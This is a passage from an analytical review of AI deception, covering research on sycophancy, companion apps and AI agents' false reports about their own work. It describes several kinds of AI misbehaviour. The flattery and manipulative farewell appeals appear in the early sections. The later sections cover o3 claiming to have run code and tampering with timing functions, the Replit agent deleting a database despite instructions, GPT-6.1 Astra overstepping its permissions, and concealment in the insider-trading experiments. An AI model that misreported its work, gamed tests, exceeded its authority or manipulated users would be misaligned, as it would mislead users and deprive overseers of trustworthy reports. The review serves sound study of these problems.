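|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Effect of support on feeling right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Effect of support on willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. This evidence is useful because it records what people wrote, not just how they rated themselves, although nobody had to send the message.

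The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, since participants tended to take neutral replies as support. The figures therefore show the difference between the effects of support and criticism, but not how much of it came from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. They also don't show how many people ended up with a false belief. In the imagined conflicts, there was at least a consensus that the participant was in the wrong. In the real ones, nobody had heard the other side, and some of the people who felt more right may have been right.

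Supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Much of this sycophancy is therefore omission in the sense used earlier, which a fact-checker would not catch. The user has probably already left out the other side, and the assistant doesn't ask for it.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. All the replies came from AI. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI, but it changed their judgement just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

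People also preferred the supportive replies, rating them 9–15% higher in quality, and were about 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. Many described the chatbot that agreed with them as "objective" or "fair", and people who thought their adviser was objective changed their views more. If developers train models on reactions like these, the models will become more sycophantic even if nobody intends it.

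An outside observer may notice flattery more easily than the person being flattered, who has a reason to see the praise as good judgement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) developed its measure by having people read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else and then rate the chatbot. Such ratings could help developers catch obvious flattery, but they measure what an uninvolved reader perceives.

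All three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments involved a single session. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed the effects for longer. Researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot, and those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The effect named in the title may be a serious harm, but it isn't clearly deception, because someone who starts to find friends tiring after weeks of easy agreement has changed in what they enjoy but may not believe anything false.

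### Flattery and white lies

People flatter each other too, and often think it kind. The economists Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy, in *White Lies* (2012), sort lies by who gains and who loses:

| | The other person gains | The other person loses |
|---|---|---|
| The liar gains | Pareto white lie | Selfish black lie |
| The liar loses | Altruistic white lie | Spiteful black lie |

Economists use "Pareto" to describe a change that leaves nobody worse off. In the experiment, one player saw the result of a die roll and sent a message about it to another player, who then had to choose a number. The researchers varied how much each player would earn if the second player chose wrongly. Many people told the truth even when a lie would have earned both players more money, so they seem to dislike lying itself. Others lied to help the other player even though it cost them a little money.

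Sycophancy can resemble a Pareto white lie or a selfish black lie, depending on its later effects. If the user feels better and the company keeps a customer, both gain, as in a Pareto white lie. If the user then refuses to apologise and loses a friend, the company has gained at the user's expense, so the flattery is more like a selfish black lie. Erat and Gneezy could fix the payments in advance, but the effects of a flattering answer may take months to appear. "Lie" is also only an analogy here, because these studies don't show that the assistant believed the opposite of what it wrote.

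The scheme covers only two people, so it leaves out the friend who never got an apology. This matters for personal advice because most quarrels involve someone who isn't in the conversation. A human adviser often knows both people and may have to face the other one later. Cheng and colleagues think this discourages people from validating too much, and an assistant has no such ties.

### Three kinds of robot deception

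An assistant can also mislead people about what it is. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of deception by robots. In the first, a robot misleads people about the outside world, such as by giving a false address. In the second, superficial state deception, it gives signs of a feeling or ability it lacks. In the third, hidden state deception, it conceals an ability it has. For example, a home robot might turn its head away as if to give someone privacy while another camera keeps recording.

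Danaher considers the hidden kind the most serious and compares it to betrayal. He doubts that the superficial kind is deception at all. We judge other people's feelings by their behavior, and he argues that we should do the same with a robot that consistently behaves as if it had feelings.

This argument is weaker for language models. When a person says they are sad, the best explanation is usually that they are. A model trained on human writing would produce the same words whether or not it felt anything, because people write them so often. Its words are therefore poor evidence of whether it is sad, and they can't show for certain that it has no feelings.

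*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Reuters, August 2025) describes a 76-year-old New Jersey man who exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot made by Meta. A stroke had affected his mind. The chatbot repeatedly told him that it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York, giving an address. He set out to catch a train, fell on the way, and died three days later.

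The address is an example of Danaher's first kind of deception, and the claim to be real is an example of his second. But a claim to be a real woman waiting in an apartment is false on any theory of machine feelings. The chat carried a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the false claim came up repeatedly in a conversation the man enjoyed. Reuters also found that Meta's internal rules didn't forbid its chatbots from telling users they were real people. There is no evidence that anyone at Meta wanted this man to believe the chatbot was a real woman, but the company chose the character and left out a rule that would have been easy to write.

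### Everyday illusions

Most users of assistants know that they are talking to software. The media scholar Simone Natale coined the term "banal deception" for the everyday, low-level illusions that remain even so. In *Digital media and the banalization of deception* (2024), he argues that illusions are part of how media normally work, whereas most theories treat deception as something that happens when communication goes wrong, through lies or mistakes. Film turns still pictures into movement, and an MP3 file leaves out sounds that people can't hear. Similarly, Amazon gave its assistant Alexa a human voice, and people respond to it socially even though they don't mistake Alexa for a woman.

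These illusions depend on the audience. Film viewers see movement because of how their eyes and brains process images, and they usually want the film to work. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) applies this idea to chatbots, arguing that users help produce the deception by filling in gaps with their own social expectations. It treats sycophancy as part of the same problem, since an agreeable reply keeps the conversation going smoothly.

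Natale's idea explains well why such effects are hard to notice, but it stretches the word "deception". Someone watching a film sees movement but doesn't believe that anything is moving behind the screen, so the film doesn't deceive them under the broad definition used here. "Banal deception" is therefore more useful for naming a cause, a built-in illusion, than for classifying a user as misled. To decide whether a user was misled, the coder still has to ask what the user came to believe.

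The idea of a joint production can also make users sound more responsible than they are. Narwane and colleagues discuss a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his main source of companionship and discouraged him from turning to other people. Narwane and colleagues say children are less able to resist such effects. Even if a young user contributes to an illusion, the company decided how the product would speak.

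### Human-like design as a deceptive pattern

Designers use "dark pattern" or "deceptive pattern" for a feature that steers people into choices they didn't mean to make, such as a hidden unsubscribe button. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026), argue that human-like design can be one too, because it exploits people's tendency to see human qualities in objects. They propose four levels:

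| Level | What the system does | Example | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claims nothing human | A robot vacuum that beeps | No deception to justify |
| 1 | Has human-like features but says it is a machine | "I'm just a machine" | Should be standard for most uses |
| 2 | Suggests it has aims of its own and doesn't correct the user | "I'll think about it" | With a strong reason, such as encouraging exercise |
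| 3 | Claims feelings or a lasting self | "I love our chats" | Only in rare cases, such as saving a life |

Coders could probably apply these levels to a transcript quite easily, because the levels depend on what the system says about itself. But the framework isn't consistent about intent. Babel and colleagues define deception as a deliberate act, yet they count human-like design as deception even when the designer didn't intend to deceive. They also say they take no position on whether AI can be conscious, but they call a machine's claim to selfhood "an explicit lie". It would be safer to say that the system makes a claim that nobody has good evidence for.

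Level 1 is the hardest to accept as deception. A system's friendly voice might lead people to think it has a mind, but the system corrects that belief if it keeps reminding them it is a machine. If a user still believes this, it is misleading output at most, and after enough reminders the output may not be misleading.

### What users notice

Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), surveyed 220 people about deceptive behaviour by ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. They used Natale's term "banal deception" for any false, inaccurate or misleading information that a language model gives people, so their study covers far more than human-like design. Respondents chose oversimplification most often (53.64%), followed by outdated information (42.27%), from a list that also included factual errors, misleading implications and made-up stories. They had encountered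 these problems most often when using ChatGPT for research.

The percentages match 118 and 93 of the 220 participants, so they count people, not answers. Narwane and colleagues cite the first figure as evidence that oversimplified responses are the most frequent deceptive behaviour, but a person who met one such answer in a year would count as much as someone who met one every day. An oversimplified answer may also disappoint people without causing a false belief.

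A survey of this kind also can't count successful deception, because people report only what they noticed. It would miss invented facts that nobody checked and flattery that felt like honest advice. It is better evidence of how people react once they have caught a mistake. Respondents became more cautious, though their trust could recover if they found ChatGPT useful. They held developers and the platforms that host the system responsible, and users to a lesser extent.

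### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have a commercial reason to seem human. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined how six popular apps responded to 1,200 farewells from users. About 37% of the farewells drew an emotional appeal, such as a reply that made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something they would miss, or implied that they needed permission to go. One app, meant to support mental wellbeing, used none.

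The researchers then tested these replies in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. The replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. People mostly stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The replies also made people more likely to feel manipulated and to want to stop using the app, so a company that uses them to prolong chats may lose customers.

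Curiosity or anger can keep a user talking to a chatbot even if the user believes nothing false. Someone who stays to find out what the chatbot was about to say may know that a program is trying to keep them there. This is manipulation, and it becomes deception only if, for example, the user believes that leaving will hurt someone, or the promised news doesn't exist. De Freitas and colleagues measured how long people stayed and how they felt about it, but these measures can't distinguish deception from manipulation without deception.

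DarkBench tests general chatbots with 660 prompts for six dark patterns, two of which concern the appearance of a person. "Anthropomorphism" means claiming human qualities, and "user retention" means trying to build a sense of friendship. Across 14 models, Kran and colleagues found dark patterns in 48% of the conversations. For one Llama model, the rate of user retention was 97%. The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out these behaviours, so the rates are weak evidence of how often they occur in ordinary use. A chatbot that agrees to be someone's friend, when the user proposed that fiction, also differs from one that begs a user to stay.

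### Knowing it is a machine and feeling cared for

Suppose a woman talks to a companion app every evening. She knows it is software and says so when asked. The app remembers her sister's name and asks about her day, and she feels cared for. She may not believe anything false.

The feeling itself is not a belief. People cry at films about fictional characters without mistaking the actors for them. Natale cites research showing that users of Replika, a companion app, can become strongly attached to it while knowing that it is only software. If the woman's comfort is like this, the app has affected her without deceiving her.

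But her behaviour may not match what she says. If she pays for another month because she doesn't want to hurt the app, she is acting as if it could suffer. The philosopher Tamar Gendler uses the word "alief" for an automatic response that conflicts with a person's beliefs, as when someone on a glass walkway over a canyon knows that it is safe and still trembles. The woman may believe that the app doesn't care and still have an alief that it does. Babel and colleagues cite the philosopher Marchegiani, who goes further and argues that false beliefs about a chatbot's humanity can persist even in people who know what it is, and can lead them to apply social rules that make no sense for a machine.

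A researcher could look for such beliefs by asking her whether the app thinks about her between conversations, whether it would notice if she stopped writing, and whether it will keep a secret. If she answers correctly, there is little reason to call her deceived about the app itself. But if she expects it to worry about her while she is away, she holds a false belief, whatever she says about software in general.

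She may also be wrong about the company that runs the app. She might assume that nobody else can read what she writes, when the company stores it and uses it for training. That would be close to Danaher's hidden state deception. Or she might think the app was designed to be warm for her benefit, when the company tuned it to lengthen her visits. A regulator can investigate these false beliefs without a theory of consciousness.

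### The case for human-like design

There are good reasons to make assistants talk like people. Anyone who can type and hold a conversation can use one without training, as Narwane and colleagues acknowledge. Babel and colleagues mention evidence that people behave better towards human-like machines. They also cite research that casts doubt on whether a robot can work well as a tutor or companion if it keeps denying that it has aims of its own. An assistant that avoided "I" would also be tiring to read, and most people understand its "I" as a convention, as they do a shop-door sign that reads "Sorry, we missed you".

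Companion apps can also help people. In separate experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, largely because users felt heard. It would be strange to deny a lonely person this comfort in the name of truth if they know that nobody is hearing them and still feel less lonely.

Defending an assistant's human-like style doesn't mean defending every claim it makes in that style. An AI tutor can be friendly without saying that it misses its pupil, and a companion chatbot can ask about someone's day without claiming to have spent the day waiting for them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to apologise. Their judgement changed when the reply took their side. Developers could therefore reduce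 flattery while keeping much of the warmth.

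## False reports by AI systems about their own work, and the question of intent

AI assistants sometimes make false statements about the work they have done. A coding agent may report that it ran a program or fixed a fault when it did neither. The person who delegated the work often has little except the report to go on. Investigators can usually check the report afterwards, because software can log every command an agent runs, but the log doesn't show why the report was false.

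### Code that never ran

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, tested OpenAI's o3, a model that reasoned step by step before answering. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it repeatedly claimed to have run code, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users questioned these claims, it often defended them with more invented detail.

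A model can produce such a claim the same way it invents a court case. Programmers who post answers online often mention that they ran the code, so saying this is a plausible continuation. Transluce also pointed out that o3 lost access to its private reasoning after each reply. If a user then asked how it had found a number, the model had no record of how it had done so, and an invented account could be the most likely answer.

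OpenAI no longer has o3 in production. The finding shows that such false reports occur, but not how often a current assistant makes them.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building software with an AI agent from Replit. He said the agent deleted his database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

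The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state, but he recovered the data himself. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

The second explanation seems more likely for this statement. An agent trying to play down its mistake would do better to say the data was safe. The false claim made the damage look permanent, and if Lemkin had believed it, he might have lost data he could have saved.

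LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reports that the agent also invented 4,000 users and gave false test results. This looks more like a cover-up, but the published accounts don't establish that the agent did it to hide the deletion. An agent can also fill an empty table with invented people because the program it is building needs data to display.

Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin pressed the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and run commands without permission. The claim about the commands can be checked against a log. The claim about panic is much weaker evidence, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to an angry user, and people apologising for a disaster often say they panicked.

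Masad's remedies didn't depend on the agent's motive. Replit separated development databases from those used by customers, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change live code.

### Passing a test without doing the task

Programmers check code with tests, which run it on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts any list, and it can see that the test uses the list 3, 1, 2. It could write a function that always returns 1, 2, 3. The report "all tests pass" would then be true, but it would be a misleading implication, in the terms used earlier, because a user would wrongly conclude that the function sorts lists.

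METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities, examined o3 for three weeks before its release and found that it gamed the scoring in about 1–2% of test cases. In one timed test, o3 replaced Python's standard timing functions with its own code, which returned falsely short times, according to The Decoder.

The scoring program recorded a false speed, but a program arguably has no beliefs, so nobody was deceived until a person read the score. A developer who trains a model on such scores may reward the trick without noticing it. The model would then learn to produce whatever the test accepts, which it can do without representing the developer's beliefs. Tests that the model can't see would catch the false sorting function, but catching the false time would also require a clock that the model can't change.

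### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model made false reports about its work. The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some internal tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in how it "communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

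The model also tended to go beyond what users had authorised. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it kept pursuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was, however, less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. It may be hard to train a model to push through obstacles without also making it overstep its limits, but this doesn't explain why this model's reports became less accurate.

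The press reports give no rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the increase was. They also call the model's reports "deceptive" without identifying the cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems, and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. Whether that works depends partly on whether the scoring can distinguish accurate reports from ones that merely sound honest.

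### Two coins and an insider trade

Calling any of these reports strategic deception requires evidence that the system produced the false statement because it would mislead. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that researchers often infer this from behaviour that doesn't support it. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so it should carry less weight than work that others have reviewed or replicated.

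He begins with an imaginary program that tosses two coins. One determines whether the program trades on insider information, and the other whether it admits this to the user. In a quarter of runs, the program trades and doesn't admit it. Those runs look like a crime and a cover-up, but the coin tosses are independent of each other and of anything the user might believe.

This would be true even if the behaviour were more frequent. If each coin came up "guilty" 90% of the time, the program would look deceitful in 81% of runs but would have no more of a strategy than before. A better test is whether the program conceals more when it has something to hide. The coin-flipping program fails this test because it denies trading equally often whether or not it has traded.

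Shkolnikov defines deceit as output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. He lists four mistaken inferences that researchers can make on the way to that conclusion:

| Name | What researchers observe | What they wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice or reason | The choice or reason existed at the time |
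| Selection misattribution | The model gives a false answer | The model favoured the false answer |
| Utility misattribution | The model favours a false answer | It does so because misleading someone brings an advantage |
| Emergence misattribution | The model misleads in a way that serves an objective | The strategy or objective originated in the model |

He tested each inference on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Their developers have published the models' weights, so a researcher can read the probability of each possible answer before the model outputs one.

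### A secret choice that did not exist

In the experiment on deferred commitment, Shkolnikov showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". After some further questions, he asked which option it had chosen.

The text up to that last question was identical in every run. A language model with fixed weights computes its state from the text so far, so its state was identical too, and no run could contain a choice that another run lacked. The answers to the last question were still spread across the ten options, and these differences arose only when the software picked the answer.

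The models could keep a secret choice if the instructions supplied one. When told that the choice was option 8, they later gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Luo and colleagues had repeatedly asked a model about its secret, seen its answers drift, and concluded that its belief was changing. Shkolnikov reproduced the drift, but it almost disappeared when he supplied a choice at the start.

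Explanations followed the same pattern. Once the software had picked an option and added it to the conversation, the model gave reasons for that option, though no reason had led to it. The Replit agent's talk of panic and o3's accounts of running code could have arisen this way. But the experiment doesn't show that every later explanation is invented. When Shkolnikov supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the model gave that reason. A model that writes out its reasoning before acting may also have a real record to report, if the software keeps it.

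### False answers the model did not favour

For selection misattribution, Shkolnikov gave the models a twenty-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings (it recorded seven). The models could give a false answer even when they assigned the true one a higher probability, because sampling sometimes picks the less likely option.

This happened less often than his headline result might suggest. About one answer in five was false, counting only the cases where the sampling software left the false answer available. It did so in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In the rest, it removed the false answer as too improbable. If the one-in-five rate was similar for both models, about 5% of all Gemma's answers and just over 1% of Qwen's were false.

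Bad luck in sampling is therefore a reasonable explanation for a single false "yes", but a poor one for a false report that recurs in most runs, or for o3's detailed defence of its claims. A long invented story takes hundreds of tokens, and they would not all be improbable. Early bad luck could still matter, though, because once the software picks a false word, the model continues from it.

### Whether the listener already knows

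Utility misattribution is the most relevant mistake for the cases above. To study it, Shkolnikov rebuilt a 2023 experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play an investment manager. The manager receives an insider tip and has to report to a superior after trading. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and hid it from the superior, although nobody had told it to lie.

In the new version, the manager is called Alpha and has already made the trade. Its superior, Amy, asks whether non-public information reached it before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured the preference for concealment as

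q = P(D) / (P(D) + P(T))

where P(D) is the probability of the deceptive answer and P(T) that of the truthful one. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, q is one third.

He then varied whether the instructions said that Amy already knew about the tip. A false answer could mislead her only if she didn't. Concealment brought no financial gain in either condition. The table shows how much higher the preference for concealment was, in percentage points, when Amy did not know:

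| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to which "yes" is the honest answer | 59 | 25 |
| Questions to which "no" is the honest answer | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 33 | 13 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that a model's preference can depend on whether the listener could be misled. The coin program would have shown no difference. But the effect may have a simpler explanation. To say that Amy knew, the instructions stated that the merger "was communicated to you before it was public". That sentence almost answers her question, which alone may have made the truthful answer more likely. Shkolnikov's follow-up, which used other wordings to test whether Amy's beliefs explained the effect, was inconclusive.

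His other results also don't fit the simple explanation that the model is pursuing profit. Telling Alpha to maximise returns increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains. It also increased that preference by 3 points when concealment lost money, although a model pursuing profit should have favoured concealment less in that case. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. Perhaps a profit-maximising trader is the kind of character who hides things in stories. This comparison is exploratory, because the models also failed checks that they understood which answer would cost money.

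### Where the strategy came from

A person who reads a misleading script aloud may deceive a listener using a strategy devised by the scriptwriter. Shkolnikov argues that a model playing a role is in a similar position. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers supplied the role, the pressure to perform and the tempting tip, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 had a deceptive objective of its own.

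He compared two sets of instructions. Both gave Alpha an objective and a reason to conceal, and one also spelled out the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models could reason first, the increases were about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen.

Unsurprisingly, a model told to conceal something does so more readily than one that has to think of doing so itself. Shkolnikov acknowledges that models might still work out such strategies on their own. This was also his only experiment without a preregistered plan, which a researcher files in advance so that later choices can't shape the result.

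The larger difficulty is that almost any behaviour of a model comes from its training, its instructions or the software around it. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment has established a deceptive objective belonging to the model itself, and it isn't clear what result could. But neither strategic deception, as defined here, nor deceit, as Shkolnikov defines it, requires the objective to originate in the model. If a company told an agent to keep customers happy, and the agent falsely reported finished work because customers would believe it, the deception would be strategic even though the company chose the objective. The objective's origin would still matter for deciding who is responsible and what to change.

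### Wrong answers to harmless questions

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, claim to have found deception that instructions could not explain. They gave 16 models logic puzzles about who can contact whom. For example, Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice. If contact passes along the chain and the list is complete, can Lucy contact Alice? She cannot, because there is no link from Brandon to Anna.

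The researchers compared complete chains, for which the right answer is "yes", with chains of the same length that had one link missing. A model with no bias should be about equally accurate on both. Their "deceptive intention" score is

ρ = log(P("yes" for a complete chain) / P("no" for a broken chain))

If a model gets 90% of the complete chains right but only 45% of the broken ones, ρ is log 2, or about 0.69. The score is positive if the model tends to invent links and negative if it tends to ignore them. The researchers also asked each question in reverse and combined the results, so that a general tendency to answer "yes" would cancel out.

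For the "deceptive behavior" score, Wu and colleagues followed each long question about a broken chain with a shorter one about the same missing link. The score counts how often a model got the long question wrong and the short one right. They treat the answer to the short question as the model's belief and the answer to the long one as what it chose to express, because psychologists have found that people answer simple questions more truthfully.

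Both scores rose as the chains grew from 3 names to 80, at least until weaker models began to guess. Models that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the other. Each model was also biased in a consistent direction, o3-mini towards missing links and most others towards complete chains. Wu and colleagues conclude that these are not simple errors.

Shkolnikov replies that the short answer shows what a model favours after an easier question, not what it believed earlier. The difference between complete and broken chains could reflect the limits of the model's ability. Nobody has shown that misleading the user about Lucy and Alice would benefit the model or serve any objective.

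His objection is convincing. Suppose a program can trace chains of up to 15 names and answers "complete" by default for anything longer. With 40 names, it would get nearly all the complete chains right and nearly all the broken ones wrong, then answer the short follow-up correctly. Both scores would be very high and would rise with difficulty, and the bias would always point the same way. Yet the program would not be hiding any belief about the long chain. Wu and colleagues say that neither score is enough alone, because one can reflect a systematic hallucination and the other a lack of ability, but this program has both problems at once.

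Still, the study found that models can be wrong in a consistent direction on questions that contain no incentive to mislead. Knowing which way a model tends to err is useful to someone who relies on it to check a long chain of suppliers or permissions.

### Scoring what the listener believes

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures the listener's beliefs, which avoids much of the dispute about the speaker's mind. In the study, one language model talked to another in four situations, such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. Only the seller knew the house's true features.

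Their measure, "belief misalignment", compares the buyer's errors before and after the conversation:

M = (distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) / number of the seller's remarks

Suppose the house has no garage, but the buyer first thinks there is a 0.5 probability that it has one. After two vague but cheerful remarks from the seller, the buyer's estimate rises to 0.9. The error has grown by 0.4 over two remarks, so M is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. The measure works whether the seller lied, left something out or implied something false, and a negative score means the buyer ended up better informed.

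Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of these conversations were. Belief misalignment agreed with their ratings better than four other measures did:

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Movement of the listener's beliefs away from the truth | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | Any change in the listener's beliefs | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of remarks that a judging model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
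| Falsehood count | Share of remarks that are false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A judging model's rating from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment's lead over the next measure is small. With 60 conversations, a correlation of 0.788 is compatible with a true value from about 0.67 to 0.87. Its larger lead over the count of falsehoods fits the earlier point that people can mislead without saying anything false.

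The "listener" was also a language model, so the study doesn't show what a human buyer would have believed. The study also adds up errors across several features, so telling the truth about the kitchen can offset a false impression about the garage, even if the buyer needs a garage.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceived in about 26% of turns without being told to. This figure matches the average deception count across their four situations, which is based on a judging model's verdicts rather than the listener's beliefs. The tested models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, are also old.

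Their most relevant result for the question of purpose is that later training had different effects in different situations. For the larger Llama model, training to follow instructions reduced belief misalignment from 0.52 to 0.33 when it played a nutrition adviser, but raised it from 0.20 to 0.67 when it was selling a house. This would make sense if the model misled the buyer because misleading helped it sell. Alternatively, the version without this training may have been too bad at selling to influence the buyer much. Testing the same model and changing only whether a false belief would help the seller would separate these explanations.

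The researchers also used belief misalignment as a training signal. In the house task, a small Llama model trained to keep it low had a misalignment score of 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard version. Its average task score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Developers could do something similar for a coding agent by comparing what a reader of its report believes with the log of what it did.

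### Three overlapping classes

A 2025 survey led by researchers at Peking University, also titled *AI Deception*, uses a functional definition, as Park and colleagues do. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if it leads the recipient to a belief that differs from the system's own, the recipient reasonably acts on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. The definition does not depend on intent, but applying it still requires some way to establish what the system believes.

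One proposal uses three signs to distinguish deception from hallucination. The false statement becomes more likely when it is more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it causes the recipient to act in a way that benefits the system. An invented citation that happens to impress a user once is therefore an error. It would count as deception under this proposal if the system invented citations more often when users rewarded them, and users trusted the system more as a result.

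Recurrence is the weakest of these signs, since Shkolnikov's weighted coins would also produce it. The link with usefulness is much better evidence. None of the published accounts of the Replit case includes a test for it, because they describe one agent in one situation. Someone could test a similar agent by giving it the same failed task many times and varying whether the user can see the log. If it reported success mainly to users who couldn't see the log, that would be good evidence that the false reports depended on how likely they were to be believed.

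The survey divides deceptive behaviour into three classes:

| Class | Where the deception lies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural signalling | In the system's visible words or actions | Bluffing, sycophancy |
| Internal process | In a mismatch between its reasoning and what it shows | Explanations that don't reflect how it reached an answer |
| Goal and environment | In its manipulation of its surroundings | Gaming an evaluation, collusion with other systems |

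The researchers state that one episode can fall into several classes. o3's claim to have run code was a visible signal, but its account of how it got the result was also a false picture of an internal process. When it replaced the timing functions, it manipulated its environment and produced a false signal about its speed. Two people classifying these cases could easily disagree if they had to choose one class for each.

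Some of the definitions also require intent, which the researchers had set aside. They define bluffing, for instance, as deliberately exaggerating one's abilities. A coder who reads that o3 claimed to use a laptop can tell that it exaggerated, but not whether it did so deliberately. Under Shi and colleagues' scheme, the coder could record the claim as a fabrication about the model's abilities without judging its purpose.

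## How well the classifications fit documented cases

People who propose a classification usually illustrate it with examples that suit it. A harder test is to code the same awkward cases under several classifications, as the table below does for ten cases described above. The codes are new, and one coder assigned them in a single reading, so other people could reasonably disagree with some of them.

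"Stretched" marks a category that fits only if one ignores part of its definition, such as the requirement that someone meant to deceive. The last column covers purpose, object and audience, which Shi and colleagues add to the three mechanisms. Their scheme excludes deepfakes and adversarial attacks (deliberate attempts to make an AI system misbehave), so two cases fall outside it.

| Case | Military kind | Hidden and shown | Mechanism | Purpose, object, audience |
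|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup video call | Ruse and display | Thieves repackaged, colleagues mimicked | Fabrication | Outside the scheme |
| Fake identities in AISI's test | Ruse | Purpose repackaged, supporters invented | Fabrication | Strategic, stated objectives (stretched), no fitting audience |
| "Summarise with AI" buttons | Planted information | Company's influence masked, impartial advice mimicked | Misleading implication | Outside the scheme |
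| Meta AI crediting Le Point | Planted information (stretched) | Real source repackaged (stretched) | Fabrication | Behavioural, sources, users |
| Mistral citing the Russian ministry on Volnoye | Planted information (stretched) | Lack of confirmation masked (stretched) | Misleading implication | Behavioural, world, users |
| Unnamed Russian state media in answers about Latvia's election | Concealment (stretched) | Source masked (stretched) | Omission (stretched) | Behavioural, sources, users |
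| Cursor bot's device rule | Lie (stretched) | Rule invented (stretched) | Fabrication | Behavioural, world, users |
| o3's claim to have run code | Lie (stretched) | Event invented (stretched) | Fabrication | Behavioural, abilities, users |
| GPT-4o praising someone who hung rubbish on a tree | None | Opposing view masked (stretched) | Misleading implication (stretched) | Behavioural, certainty (stretched), users |
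| "Big sis Billie" | Display (stretched) | Software repackaged, woman invented (stretched) | Fabrication | Behavioural, abilities (stretched), users |

The military kinds of deception fit three of the ten cases without stretching the definitions, and Shi and colleagues' dimensions fit five, but no case fits both. The military kinds suit cases in which a person or an agent pursued a deception, while Shi and colleagues' dimensions suit ordinary wrong answers. Fabrication, omission and misleading implication fit eight cases, because they describe only what the recipient saw or heard. These counts don't show how often each scheme would fit cases in general, since most of the ten were chosen because they are difficult.

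### Two difficult codings

Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France is hard to code because it came after someone had made the fake Le Point video and pro-Russian websites had spread it. The table codes only the answer. "Planted information" describes what the websites did, and it fits Meta AI's answer only in the sense that the answer repeated planted material. Similarly, the maker of the video repackaged propaganda as journalism, and Meta AI only repeated it in that form.

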